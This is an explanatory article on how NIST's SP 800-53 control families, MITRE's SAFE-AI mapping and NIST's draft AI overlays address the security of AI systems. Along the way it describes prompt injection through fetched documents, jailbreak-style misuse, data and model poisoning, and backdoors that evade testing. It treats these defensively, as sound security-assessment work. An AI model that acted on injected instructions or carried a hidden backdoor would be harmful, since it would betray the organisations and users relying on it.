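# Control families for the security of AI systems

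## What a control family is and what AI adds to a security baseline

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation or computer system must have, written so that an assessor can check it. Examples include locking an account after several failed logins and screening staff before giving them a key to the server room. Standards bodies and industry groups publish lists of controls, called control catalogues, and organisations select from them. A catalogue can contain hundreds of controls, so they are grouped by subject into control families, such as access control, incident response and physical protection. Some catalogues call these families domains.

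The older catalogues cover servers, networks, staff and software that does what its programmers wrote. An AI system has all of these, so the older controls still apply. It also contains a trained model, whose behaviour is learned from data. Anyone securing such a system must decide which controls to add and which family each belongs in.

The US government's catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and usually cited as SP 800-53 Revision 5. Federal agencies must use it for their information systems, and state governments and private companies may use it. Several efforts to write controls for AI build on it. Its security controls protect the confidentiality of a system and its information (only authorized people can read it), their integrity (nobody changes them without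 permission) and their availability (they work when people need them). Revision 5 merged privacy controls, which manage risks to the people the information describes, into the same list.

### The twenty families

NIST sorts its controls into twenty families, each with a two-letter code.

| Code | Family | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Access Control | Who and what may reach which resources |
| AT | Awareness and Training | Teaching staff about threats and their own duties |
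| AU | Audit and Accountability | Keeping logs and reviewing them |
| CA | Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | Testing the controls and approving a system for use |
| CM | Configuration Management | Approved settings, and changes to them |
| CP | Contingency Planning | Backups and recovery after a failure |
| IA | Identification and Authentication | Proof of identity for users and devices |
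| IR | Incident Response | Handling a breach |
| MA | Maintenance | Repairs, and the people and tools that carry them out |
| MP | Media Protection | Disks, paper and other storage |
| PE | Physical and Environmental Protection | Doors, power, fire, temperature |
| PL | Planning | Security and privacy plans for each system |
| PM | Program Management | The security programme of the whole organisation |
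| PS | Personnel Security | Screening staff, and what happens when they leave |
| PT | PII Processing and Transparency | Use of personally identifiable information (PII), consent and notice |
| RA | Risk Assessment | Finding weaknesses and estimating the harm |
| SA | System and Services Acquisition | Buying and building systems, and demands on developers |
| SC | System and Communications Protection | Network boundaries, encryption, isolation |
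| SI | System and Information Integrity | Malicious code, monitoring, checks on input |
| SR | Supply Chain Risk Management | Suppliers, the origin of components, counterfeits |

The families are in alphabetical order by code. NIST says this order implies no priority among them and no sequence for implementing them. Within a family, the numbers only reflect the order in which controls joined the catalogue, so AU-2's lower number doesn't make it more important than AU-12 or a prerequisite for it.

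### One control taken apart: AU-2

AU-2, Event Logging, governs which events a system logs. It is a good example because it is short and nearly every system needs it.

The main part of the entry is the requirement. Under AU-2, an organisation must list the types of event its system can log, consult the other parts of the organisation that need audit information, specify which events the system will log and how often, explain why those events are enough to investigate an incident afterwards, and review the selection regularly. NIST leaves blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, for the events the system can log, the events it will log and the interval between reviews, so the requirement itself names no particular event. Elsewhere in the catalogue, a parameter can be a list of options. For example, an addition to AU-5 lets the organisation choose whether to reject or delay network traffic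 that threatens to fill the log storage.

These blanks matter a good deal for AI because the values an organisation fills in become part of the control, and the assessor tests the system against the completed text. A company that runs a chatbot could fill in failed logins and password changes, log both, and satisfy the letter of AU-2 without ever recording a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. Under the same wording, it could also fill in prompts, the model's answers and every call the model makes to another program.

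A discussion follows the requirement, explaining the control and offering advice. For AU-2, the advice is to consider the level at which to log (down to single network packets, if necessary), to cover related events such as the steps of a transaction across several machines, and to remember that a log can itself expose personal information. The discussion of the neighbouring control AU-3 adds that this risk is greater when the log records inputs, as a log of prompts does.

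The entry then lists related controls. AU-2 has 34, of which only seven belong to the AU family. The other 27 come from twelve other families and range from user accounts (AC-2) to physical access to buildings (PE-3), so a decision about logging has consequences well outside the AU family.

The last part of a control is its control enhancements, which are numbered additions that extend or strengthen the base control. AU-2 once had four, but NIST has withdrawn them all. It moved two into AU-12, one into the text of AU-2 itself and one into AC-6(9), an enhancement in a different family. NIST does not reuse the old numbers, so references in older documents do not point to the wrong text. AU-4, which covers log storage, has an active enhancement, AU-4(1), which requires the organisation to move logs to a different system from the one that produced them. An organisation that selects AU-4(1) must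 also implement AU-4.

### How an organisation chooses its controls

No organisation implements the whole catalogue. A companion document, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), contains ready-made selections of controls called baselines. It has one each for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and a separate one for privacy.

To find the impact level, the organisation separately rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system, so a system rated low for confidentiality and availability but high for integrity is a high-impact system. NIST's reason for this "high water mark" is that the three properties depend on one another, so an attacker who breaks one can usually go on to damage the others.

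SP 800-53B lists the contents of each baseline in twenty tables, one for each family. According to the *Baseline coverage heat map* on the reference site cyber.trackr.live, the low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements, moderate has 287, high has 370 and privacy has 96. The increase from low to moderate is larger than the increase from moderate to high. In the AC family, the count goes from 11 to 39 and then to 46. Least privilege (AC-6), which gives each user and program only the rights it needs, enters at moderate, so a low-impact system can meet its baseline without it. Penetration testing (CA-8), in which testers try to break in, enters only at high.

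The baselines assume general-purpose, networked systems with several users. NIST warns that they do not address hostile insiders or "advanced persistent threats" (skilled attackers who pursue a target for a long time). An organisation that expects either will probably need more controls than its baseline contains.

Fitting a baseline to a real system is called tailoring. Much of it consists of removing controls that don't apply, such as a control on wireless networks where there is no wireless network. Sometimes an organisation substitutes one control for another. For example, a small organisation that cannot split a sensitive task between two people may audit that task more often instead. Organisations also fill in the controls' parameters, decide which controls a central team will run for many systems, add controls from the catalogue where their own risk assessment shows a need, and specify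 implementation details that the general text leaves open. NIST requires an organisation to account for every control in the baseline in the system's security plan and to record its reason for dropping any of them.

One organisation can also tailor controls for many others. FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for US federal agencies, added seven controls to NIST's 149 low-impact controls, for a total of 156 (FedRAMP, *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*). Tailored controls can also be published as an overlay, which is a set of controls for one kind of system, technology or threat, with parameter values and guidance. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, and says an overlay can build on a baseline or stand alone (NIST, 2026).

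Impact level, assumptions and risk determine which controls apply, regardless of family. For example, AC-4, which governs the flow of information within and between systems, has 30 current enhancements, but only the one on encrypted traffic appears in a baseline. The other 29 belong to the same family, but a system needs them only if someone decides that it does.

### What families are good for

The most obvious use of control families is to divide ownership of controls, though families neither rank controls nor select them. Controls on buildings, personnel and incident response tend to serve every system in an organisation, and NIST recommends them as candidates for "common controls", which one team implements and other systems inherit. A facilities department can take most of the physical and environmental protection (PE) family, and a human resources department most of personnel security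 (PS). Families can also divide work between organisations. According to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 baselines have been approved and released* (2023), the federal agency keeps the whole program management (PM) family, so cloud providers' baselines include none of it.

The division is only preliminary. NIST cautions that a control's wording does not determine who should run it, and many controls end up as hybrids. A central team might write the template for a contingency plan, while the owner of each system fills it in. NIST also warns that under such arrangements neither side may be sure who is responsible for the rest of the control.

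Families also shape written policy. In nineteen of the twenty, the first control (AC-1, AU-1 and so on) is called Policy and Procedures and requires the organisation to have a policy on that family's subject. The exception is PM, which starts with a plan for the whole organisation's security programme. A new family therefore normally requires a new policy, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

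Assessors also plan by family, since one interview with the network team can cover much of SC and one visit to the data centre can cover much of PE. NIST suggests thinking in "capabilities" as well, which are sets of controls that together achieve one purpose. Its example is secure remote authentication, which takes four enhancements from IA and one from SC. When controls are assessed one by one, a single failure may or may not matter to the protection the organisation wanted. To find out, the assessor has to group controls by purpose, across families. This makes organising controls by family a weakness for AI systems if, as seems likely, the defence against a single attack on a model draws on half a dozen families.

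### The supply chain family as a precedent

The set of families has grown over time. Seventeen of the twenty match the minimum security requirements in FIPS 200, an earlier federal standard. The other three, PM, PT and SR, came later, and SR, on supply chain risk, is new in Revision 5. NIST explains in a footnote that all three address matters "pertaining to federal mandates" that emerged after FIPS 200. It also cites a renewed emphasis on supply chain security and the need for organisations to state clearly what they require of suppliers, but it does not argue that the older families were incapable of holding supply chain controls.

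Much of SR, the supply chain family, consists of older material that NIST moved out of SA, the acquisition family. The tables in NIST's baselines document show what was moved. For example, SA-19 became SR-11, on component authenticity, and parts of SA-12 became enhancements of SR-4, on where components come from. The move did not separate the two families cleanly. Of the sixteen controls that NIST lists as applying to developers, eight are in SA and eight are in SR.

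A change of this kind also affects programs that use the catalogue. When FedRAMP adopted Revision 5, its low baseline grew from 125 controls to 156, which FedRAMP attributes to NIST's new controls, including those for supply chain risk management. Its moderate and high baselines shrank in the same revision, for other reasons. Smaller updates are easier to adopt. NIST released version 5.2.0 of the catalogue in August 2025, and FedRAMP, which calls that update minor, planned to adopt the changes without asking for public comment.

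For AI, the precedent shows that NIST will create a new control family when a subject becomes important enough and lawmakers take an interest. It also shows that a new family can consist largely of existing controls under a new heading. The benefit in that case is that one person can be responsible for the subject and one policy can cover it.

### What a trained model adds

A trained model brings assets that an ordinary system lacks, including its weights, training data and prompts. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files gets the model without paying to train it. The training data determines how the model behaves, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the model, and the model's answers can reproduce pieces of the data. In a system built on a language model, the prompts include the developer's standing instructions,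 the user's questions and often documents or web pages that the system fetches. The model receives all of this as text, so a sentence buried in a fetched web page can work as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

Older controls protect some of this well enough. Least privilege limits who can open a file of model weights, and encryption protects the file on disk. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2 E2025), covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to conventional cybersecurity. It lists four classes of attack on generative AI, which produces text or images. The first three also apply to predictive AI, which classifies and forecasts.

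In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Altered images have led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or changes training data, or tampers with the model itself, and the damage appears once the model is in use. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

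Privacy attacks extract information the owner meant to keep confidential. An attacker who queries a model may learn whether a certain person's record was in the training data, recover part of that record, or gather information about the model's weights.

Misuse covers attempts to bypass the protections that developers build into a model to prevent harmful uses, for example with a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

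SP 800-53 uses "privacy" for matters concerning personal information and the people it describes. Vassilev and colleagues, like other machine learning researchers, also use the word for the secrecy of the model, which a security officer would call confidentiality. A reader who matched the two documents word for word would wrongly classify an attack that extracts a company's model weights under consent and notice.

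The classes matter to a catalogue writer because attacks in each of them can often succeed without breaking the conventional controls. Vassilev and colleagues describe "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. If such an attacker has a valid account and sends only permitted requests, access control will not block them. Integrity checks can show that nobody has changed a dataset since its approval, but they do not detect poisoned examples that were already in it. In what the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels, so a reviewer who looks for mislabelled examples may find none. Input validation (SI-10 in SP 800-53) works best where the right format is known in advance, and an injected prompt is usually a well-formed sentence.

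Vassilev and colleagues point out that no proofs of security exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that there are theoretical limits on how well some common defences can work. Most defences are used because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them. An assessor can confirm that a company filters the prompts to its model, but it is harder to tell how much protection the filter gives, and that may change within months. A control for AI may therefore need to require repeated testing, where an older control could require only that a mechanism be in place.

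The attacks also overlap too much to give a new catalogue clearly separate groups to copy. The taxonomy's index groups attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve, and it lists prompt injection under integrity, privacy and misuse, with the same identifier each time.

### Where the addition can go

A catalogue writer who wants to cover these attacks can keep the existing families and reinterpret their controls. For example, the blanks in AU-2 can be filled in with prompts as easily as with logins. This approach keeps the current owners, policies and assessment procedures in place, and nobody has to learn new codes. But it scatters the AI-specific material across many headings, and a team that works only on the model may struggle to find it. It also depends on the existing controls being worded broadly enough. NIST, whose AI overlays start from existing controls, has asked reviewers whether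 any new ones are needed.

Another option is to keep the old families and add one for the model, as NIST did for supply chains and as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, did when it extended its Cloud Controls Matrix to AI. This makes the model's controls easy to find and makes it easy to put someone in charge of them. It also leads to disputes over which family a control belongs to. Encryption of the weights could go in the new family or in SC, and a check on a downloaded model could go in the new family or in SR. If a control appears in both, two teams may do the same work, or each may leave it to the other.

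The most radical option is to group controls by the attack they stop, the part of the system they protect, or the stage of the model's life at which they apply, instead of by subject. An engineer who prepares training data could then find everything relevant to that job in one place, which none of the twenty families offers. But organisations that already use SP 800-53 or something like it would have to match each entry in the new catalogue to the policies, owners and assessment reports they keep under AC, AU and the other families.

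## MITRE SAFE-AI: finding the existing controls that AI affects

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) takes the most cautious approach to adapting a control catalogue to AI. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and is written mainly for people who draft and assess security plans. The paper leaves the text of SP 800-53, which NIST had not yet revised for AI, unchanged and adds no controls or families. It identifies 100 existing controls, 11 of them enhancements, as potentially affected by AI, and provides questions for assessors to ask about each.

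SAFE-AI describes threats to AI in terms of controls that agencies already use, so that agencies need to change their assessment plans only for the affected controls and assessors can keep to a process they know.

### From a known attack to an assessor's question

SAFE-AI starts from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both list tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. ATLAS also lists mitigations, such as keeping a history of every dataset, but it does not express them as SP 800-53 controls, so SAFE-AI links the two.

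Kressel and colleagues first drew up a table of 40 threats, most of them tied to an ATLAS technique. For each threat they wrote a "concern", a paragraph on what the threat means for a system that contains AI. The concern for denial of service, for example, is that AI needs expensive specialised hardware, which an attacker can overload with inputs that take a lot of computation to answer.

They then divided the system into four elements:

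- The environment is the infrastructure, including the network, computing power and storage.
- The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
- The AI model is the program that turns input into predictions, text or other output.
- AI data is the data used to train and tune models.

For each threat, the table has a cell for each element that lists the relevant controls. One control can appear in several cells, because restricting access to a server differs from restricting access to a training set. Another column describes the residual risk, which remains once the controls are in place.

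The four elements are supposed to cover the whole system, but prompts fit them poorly. The definition of AI data includes only training and tuning data. The two rows on prompt injection list all their controls under the platform and the environment, which is reasonable because a filter on prompts runs in the software around the model. But no column obviously covers the documents that a chatbot fetches, which may contain injected instructions.

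The last step is a set of questions for each control and element, with template answers. For least privilege (AC-6), an assessor looking at the platform asks what stops a language model from having too much autonomy, while an assessor looking at AI data asks which groups can access the training data and whether any role has more access than it needs.

The templates let the organisation decide most of the content. For AU-2 and the model, the assessor asks which events the system logs for model access and use, and the template answer is a blank followed by "are logged", so an organisation can still leave out prompts, as AU-2 itself allows. The AU-3 template does require at least the time, the person and the type of action, but it does not mention prompts either.

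SAFE-AI fits into NIST's Risk Management Framework, the seven-step procedure by which federal agencies choose, implement and check controls. It changes three of the steps. In the preparation step, an agency brings in AI experts, reconsiders how much AI risk it will accept and checks that its common controls suit AI systems. In the selection step, it adds the AI threats to the system's security plan. In the assessment step, its assessors add the new questions to their interviews, but the format of their reports stays the same.

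The table will need regular revision because ATLAS changes much faster than SP 800-53. SAFE-AI's copy of ATLAS has 14 tactics, and the July 2026 release has 16. One of the additions is lateral movement, and MITRE notes in describing it that AI agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project that began in 2024 has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

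### The "loss of models" row

The first row of the table shows how the method works. Kressel and colleagues use "loss of models" to mean that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. The attacker might get in through unpatched software, weak access control or poor protection of the organisation's assets. They consider access control the main defence, especially control of write access.

| Element | Controls |
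|---|---|
| Environment | AC-3 Access Enforcement, AC-6 Least Privilege, CM-7 Least Functionality, SC-37 Out-of-band Channels |
| AI platform | AC-3, AC-5 Separation of Duties, AC-6, AU-2 Event Logging, CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change |
| AI model | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, AU-3 Content of Audit Records, CM-5, CM-7, SC-24 Fail in a Known State, SI-20 Tainting |
| AI data | AC-6 |

The row contains ten different controls from five families. Most of them limit who can alter the model. AC-3 and AC-6 deny write access to people who don't need it, AC-5 splits sensitive work between people, and CM-5 restricts who may make changes. CM-7 removes functions that the system doesn't need and an attacker could use. The two AU controls record what happened, and SC-24 makes the system fail into a state the organisation chose in advance. For SC-37, the assessor asks how the organisation stops anyone from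 bypassing the usual channels to bring models or data into the environment.

SI-20 (tainting) is harder to explain. It means planting something in the information that will reveal whether anyone has taken it out of the organisation. That helps against theft, which has its own row, "model exposure", but does little for a model that an attacker has deleted or corrupted.

Kressel and colleagues name two residual risks. Access controls do not stop insiders who already have access, and someone could corrupt a model without anyone noticing. For the insider risk, they refer to the row on insider threats, which adds controls including an insider threat programme (PM-12) and system monitoring (SI-4).

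SAFE-AI gives no such reference for the second, but its list includes a relevant control, SI-7, which covers the integrity of software and information. The SI-7 questions about the model concern the tools that check for unauthorised changes and the response when they find one. Comparing the weights file with a stored hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, would reveal any alteration. The row also omits backups (CP-9), which would let the organisation restore the model and which appear in a separate row on backup limitations. An agency that used the "loss of models" row as a complete checklist would therefore have weaker protection than the full list offers.

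### How the 100 controls are distributed

SAFE-AI lists its 100 controls in order of their codes. The table below shows how many controls are in each family and how many of those SAFE-AI marks for the model, the data or both.

| Family | Controls | Marked for model or data |
|---|---|---|
| SC System and Communications Protection | 18 | 7 |
| AC Access Control | 17 | 8 |
| SA System and Services Acquisition | 9 | 6 |
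| SI System and Information Integrity | 9 | 5 |
| SR Supply Chain Risk Management | 9 | 7 |
| CM Configuration Management | 7 | 3 |
| IA Identification and Authentication | 7 | 0 |
| AU Audit and Accountability | 5 | 3 |
| PM Program Management | 4 | 2 |
| CA Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | 3 | 1 |
| MA Maintenance | 3 | 0 |
| PL Planning | 3 | 2 |
| CP Contingency Planning | 2 | 1 |
| RA Risk Assessment | 2 | 0 |
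| AT Awareness and Training | 1 | 1 |
| PE Physical and Environmental Protection | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **46** |

Two families, SC and AC, account for 35 of the controls, which is unsurprising because both are large. The supply chain family stands out more, because SAFE-AI marks nine of its twelve base controls. Kressel and colleagues point out that most organisations will get their large language models from someone else and have little or no means of judging the risk of running them. These organisations therefore have to ask where a model came from to assess some of the risks they cannot assess by inspecting it.

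More than half the list, 54 controls, concerns only the environment and the platform, which an AI system shares with any other system, although some questions about them are specific to AI. Only 36 controls apply to the model itself, and these do not include penetration testing (CA-8) or vulnerability scanning (RA-5).

The list has no controls from incident response (IR), media protection (MP), personnel security (PS) or the processing of personal information (PT). An AI system still needs these families, because the agency's ordinary baseline still applies, but Kressel and colleagues found nothing in them that AI changes enough to mention. This is hard to accept for incident response, since they call for organisations to share information with incident databases under two of their own concerns, on backdoors and on zero-day exploits.

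According to SAFE-AI's baseline column, 78 of the 100 controls are in the moderate baseline and another seven are in the high baseline. SAFE-AI therefore mostly changes what assessors ask about controls that a system already has. The other 15 are in no baseline, so an agency would have to add them. They include signed components (CM-14), component provenance (SR-4) and three of the AC-4 enhancements on information flow.

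The list reflects one team's judgement, and another team working from the same catalogue would probably choose a somewhat different hundred controls. It is also rough in places. Kressel and colleagues exclude fairness from their scope, yet CM-2 (baseline configuration) and PL-4 (rules of behaviour) are on the list only because of a row on AI bias. AC-7 deals with failed logins, but its questions are about simultaneous sessions, idle users and fake identities. Some rows seem to have been written for a tax agency. One concern is about Google's DocumentAI, and a residual risk elsewhere involves tax forms that reach the model without passing an IRS gatekeeper.

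### Controls shared with a provider

Many agencies will use a model that runs on another organisation's servers. Kressel and colleagues say that the controls on such a service are typically hybrid, meaning the provider implements part of each control and the customer implements the rest. The customer inherits the provider's part but must establish exactly what that part includes and record the division in its security plan.

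The provider and the customer each control things the other cannot reach. For least privilege, the provider decides which of its engineers can open the weights file, and the customer decides which of its staff can use the model and which of its databases the model can search. For logging, the provider can record every request that reaches its servers, but if all of them arrive through one shared account, only the customer knows which employee sent each one.

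For a hosted model, the provider would be responsible for most of the controls under "AI model" in the loss of models row, because the customer never holds the weights. The customer's work is mostly contracts and checks. The questions for SR-8 cover whether a supplier must promptly report a compromise, and those for SR-2 cover how the customer reviews changes to a model it does not maintain. Three enhancements of SA-9 cover where a provider stores and processes data and who holds the encryption keys. None of the three is in a baseline, so a customer that relies only on its baseline might never raise these matters with its provider.

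SAFE-AI does not specify how to divide responsibility for any particular control. Its columns separate the parts of the system rather than the parties responsible for them, so each agency has to work out the division itself.

### One control for a poisoned model

The table's second row, "model poisoning", is the hardest test of the approach. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Poison AI Model* describes several ways to poison a model, including changing its weights directly, training it on poisoned data and fine-tuning it further. Kressel and colleagues warn that the attack surface may be very large. Yet the row contains only one control, SR-3 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes), under the AI model, and the other three cells are empty. According to the residual risk column, attacks may go undetected "even with vigilant monitoring and testing".

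SR-3 covers only part of the threat. Its question for the model concerns the chain of custody, the record of who has held the model on its way to the organisation. According to another of MITRE's ATLAS entries, *Poison Training Data*, poisoned data can enter through the supply chain or after an attacker has broken into the system. A chain of custody helps with poisoning through the supply chain but does little about poisoning after a break-in.

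SP 800-53 has more controls relevant to poisoning than this row lists, and the omissions are mostly due to SAFE-AI's mapping. The concern described in the row calls for controlled access to models and data, continual testing, and baselines for the data and the model's performance. SP 800-53 has controls for access and testing, and SAFE-AI lists AC-3, AC-6 and CA-2 (Control Assessments) for the model, but not in this row. The row on backdoors and malware, which describes much the same attack, contains 17 controls. In its July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE links model poisoning to access control, cleaning of training data, tests for backdoor triggers, and signatures on model files. CM-14 could cover the signatures, but SAFE-AI marks it only for the environment and the platform, and the questions for CM-14 are about installing patches.

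The catalogue still has a gap when all these controls are in place. Access control, hashes and signatures cannot show that a model was clean when the organisation approved it. That requires testing how the model behaves, and SAFE-AI puts its questions about such tests under controls that fit them poorly. Assessors ask about backdoors under SI-3, which was written for malicious code, and about poisoned data under SI-4, which was written for system monitoring. A backdoor in a model's weights is not code that a virus scanner could recognise, so SI-3 covers it only if read very broadly.

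SA-11, which covers testing by developers, looks like a better fit for addressing poisoning. It lets an organisation specify the depth and coverage of the tests, which could include a search for backdoor triggers. SAFE-AI does not include SA-11 in its 100 controls. Poisoning may not require a new control, but someone must specify what the tests include, whether in a parameter, an enhancement or a separate control.

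Even then, the test might fail. SI-4 has one of the few template answers with real content. The organisation builds a set of test cases with answers from humans, compares the model's results with them and investigates any deviation. This could catch poisoning that makes a model worse in general, but a model with a backdoor would pass unless the test cases contained its trigger. No catalogue can remove this difficulty, because it comes from the state of the technology.

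SAFE-AI could not determine whether SP 800-53 needs new controls for AI, because its method only identifies existing ones. A cell in the table would be empty both when no existing control fits a threat and when the threat does not affect the element.

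## NIST's AI overlays: adjusting existing controls

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI by writing overlays. Like MITRE's SAFE-AI, they start from a list of known attacks on AI. SAFE-AI only adds questions for assessors, but an overlay can fill in a control's parameters, add to its discussion or change the requirement itself. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline with eleven worked examples, but no draft overlay.

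### The project and its schedule

In August 2025, NIST released the concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project and opened a Slack channel for people who wanted to help. The idea came from feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, NIST's guide to AI and cybersecurity, according to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* (NIST, 2025).

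In the NIST webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained why the overlays build on the existing SP 800-53 catalogue. They expect AI systems to need largely the same controls as any other software. Many organisations already use the catalogue, and their assessors could keep using NIST's current assessment procedures. Pillitteri and Vassilev also said that guidance on AI security is often very high-level, and that organisations need guidelines that assessors can apply consistently.

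The concept paper proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI models. In January 2026, NIST issued the annotated outline for discussion at a second Cyber AI Profile workshop. NIST planned five reports, the last covering both agent use cases.

| Report | Contents |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology for the whole series |
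| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or in groups |

NIST has fallen behind its schedule for the overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it promised drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. Neither had appeared by 2 December 2026, when the January outline was still the newest overlay document on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST planned to draft the other volumes through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

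The web page's title reflects a change of name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so COSAiS became COSIS on 20 October. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, and the use cases are unchanged, so "Predictive SI" still includes software that sorts job applications. In this catalogue, SI is already the code of the System and Information Integrity family, so an "SI control" could now mean either a control in that family or a control for AI.

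### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST first matches the attacks in its AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and finally tailors the selected controls to the use case.

The predictive AI overlay has two use cases, and either may run on the organisation's own servers or a provider's. In the first, a model reads sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and orders repairs. In the second, a model reads job applicants' CVs, predicts how well each person would do in the job and makes a first selection. The organisation later updates the maintenance model with the repairs that proved necessary, and the recruitment model with the results of interviews and hires, so bad data can reach either model both before and after deployment. The recruitment model is more exposed because anyone who applies for a job can send it a file.

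NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level and that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline. It also assumes a working security programme with policies, assessments and a process for managing risk. The overlay can therefore concentrate on what AI changes, but it is unsuitable as a complete list of safeguards. It can include a control enhancement without its base control, because NIST assumes that the base control already protects the underlying computer system. An organisation that has not implemented the baseline could follow the overlay and add enhancements to controls it does not have.

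The overlay still includes baseline controls despite this assumption. Five of the eleven worked examples are in the moderate baseline, and NIST includes them because they need some explanation for AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev also note that organisations do not apply every control to every part of a system. For example, a company may enforce least privilege on its servers but never have considered it for the programs that train its model. They want organisations to compare their existing controls with the AI risks they face and look for risks that those controls miss.

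Pillitteri and Vassilev use model poisoning as their example and list eleven controls and enhancements for it from five families. They mark the list as unfinished. It includes SR-3, on supply chain processes, which was the only control SAFE-AI listed for this attack, along with least privilege (AC-6), control over changes (CM-3), protection of stored information (SC-28) and integrity checks (SI-7(1)). The two teams used the same catalogue and reached very different answers, so SAFE-AI's single entry is poor evidence that SP 800-53 has little to offer. But NIST wrote none of the eleven for examining a trained model, so a backdoor already present when the model arrived could go undetected. To look for one, an organisation has to test how the model behaves or inspect its weights and internal activity.

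### Least privilege in the template

Each control in an overlay will have an entry with the same layout. The entry records whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which stages of the model's life it applies to (training, deployment, maintenance or all of them) and any assumptions. It then gives the tailoring, which can include parameter values, changes to the requirement, additions to the discussion, related controls from outside SP 800-53 and further references. The entry ends with the identifiers of the relevant attacks in AI 100-2.

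Least privilege (AC-6, written AC-06 in the outline) is in the moderate baseline, and NIST applies it to every stage of the model's life cycle. NIST assumes that the AI system may share the organisation's general identity and access management.

NIST leaves the requirement unchanged and adds a paragraph of discussion. The organisation should work out the minimum rights that models, services and pipelines need, as well as those that people need. (A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains or runs a model.) It should consider giving each training pipeline, each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent its own identity, and should limit service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects the necessary rights to change as the model moves between stages.

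Suppose the recruitment system uses one account for both the program that reads CVs and the program that retrains the model. An attacker who takes over the CV reader with a malicious file can then rewrite the training data. If each program has its own account, the CV reader has no access to that data, and the logs record which program made each change.

The taxonomy's index lists the two identifiers in this entry as model poisoning and data poisoning. Separate accounts reduce the number of people and programs that could carry out either attack from inside the system. Separate accounts do not stop an attacker who applies for many jobs with misleading CVs, because those CVs enter the system by the permitted route.

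### Vulnerability scanning in the template

RA-5 requires an organisation to scan its systems for known weaknesses and fix what it finds. The control is also in the moderate baseline and applies throughout the model's life. NIST assumes that the organisation can build on its existing scanning tools and processes.

This is the only one of the eleven examples in which NIST fills in a parameter. RA-5 leaves the frequency of scans blank, and the outline proposes scans at three times:

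- when the organisation deploys the system
- after any significant change to the model or its pipeline
- at intervals that the organisation chooses on the basis of a risk assessment

The second item extends the control, because retraining a model would now call for a scan even if nobody had changed a server. The third leaves part of the blank for the organisation to fill. NIST does not fill RA-5's other blanks, including how soon the organisation must fix a weakness.

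The added discussion lists parts of an AI system that an ordinary scan may miss, such as machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, short-lived computing resources, and the files that make up a model. NIST asks organisations to consider how to extend their tools to cover these parts.

NIST links RA-5 to model poisoning and to targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs. The link is indirect because vulnerability scanners mostly compare software with lists of known flaws. A scan could find a flaw in a library that an attacker might use to reach the model, but it would not show that an attacker had already altered the weights, since those lists don't include poisoned models.

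### What the eleven examples add

The examples come from six families: AC, CM, RA, SA, SC and SI. Six of them, all enhancements, are outside the moderate baseline.

| Control | In moderate baseline | What NIST adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 Least Privilege | Yes | Minimum rights for models, services and pipelines |
| CM-2 Baseline Configuration | Yes | Machine learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings in the approved configuration |
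| CM-4 Impact Analyses | Yes | The effect of small changes on the model's behaviour |
| RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | When to scan, and which AI components to include |
| SA-11(2) Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Weaknesses in the model, datasets and tools |
| SA-15(1) Quality Metrics | No | Standards a model should meet before deployment |
| SA-15(8) Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Lessons from earlier predictive AI systems |
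| SC-5(3) Detection and Monitoring (denial of service) | No | Uncontrolled queries, harmful input and runaway retraining |
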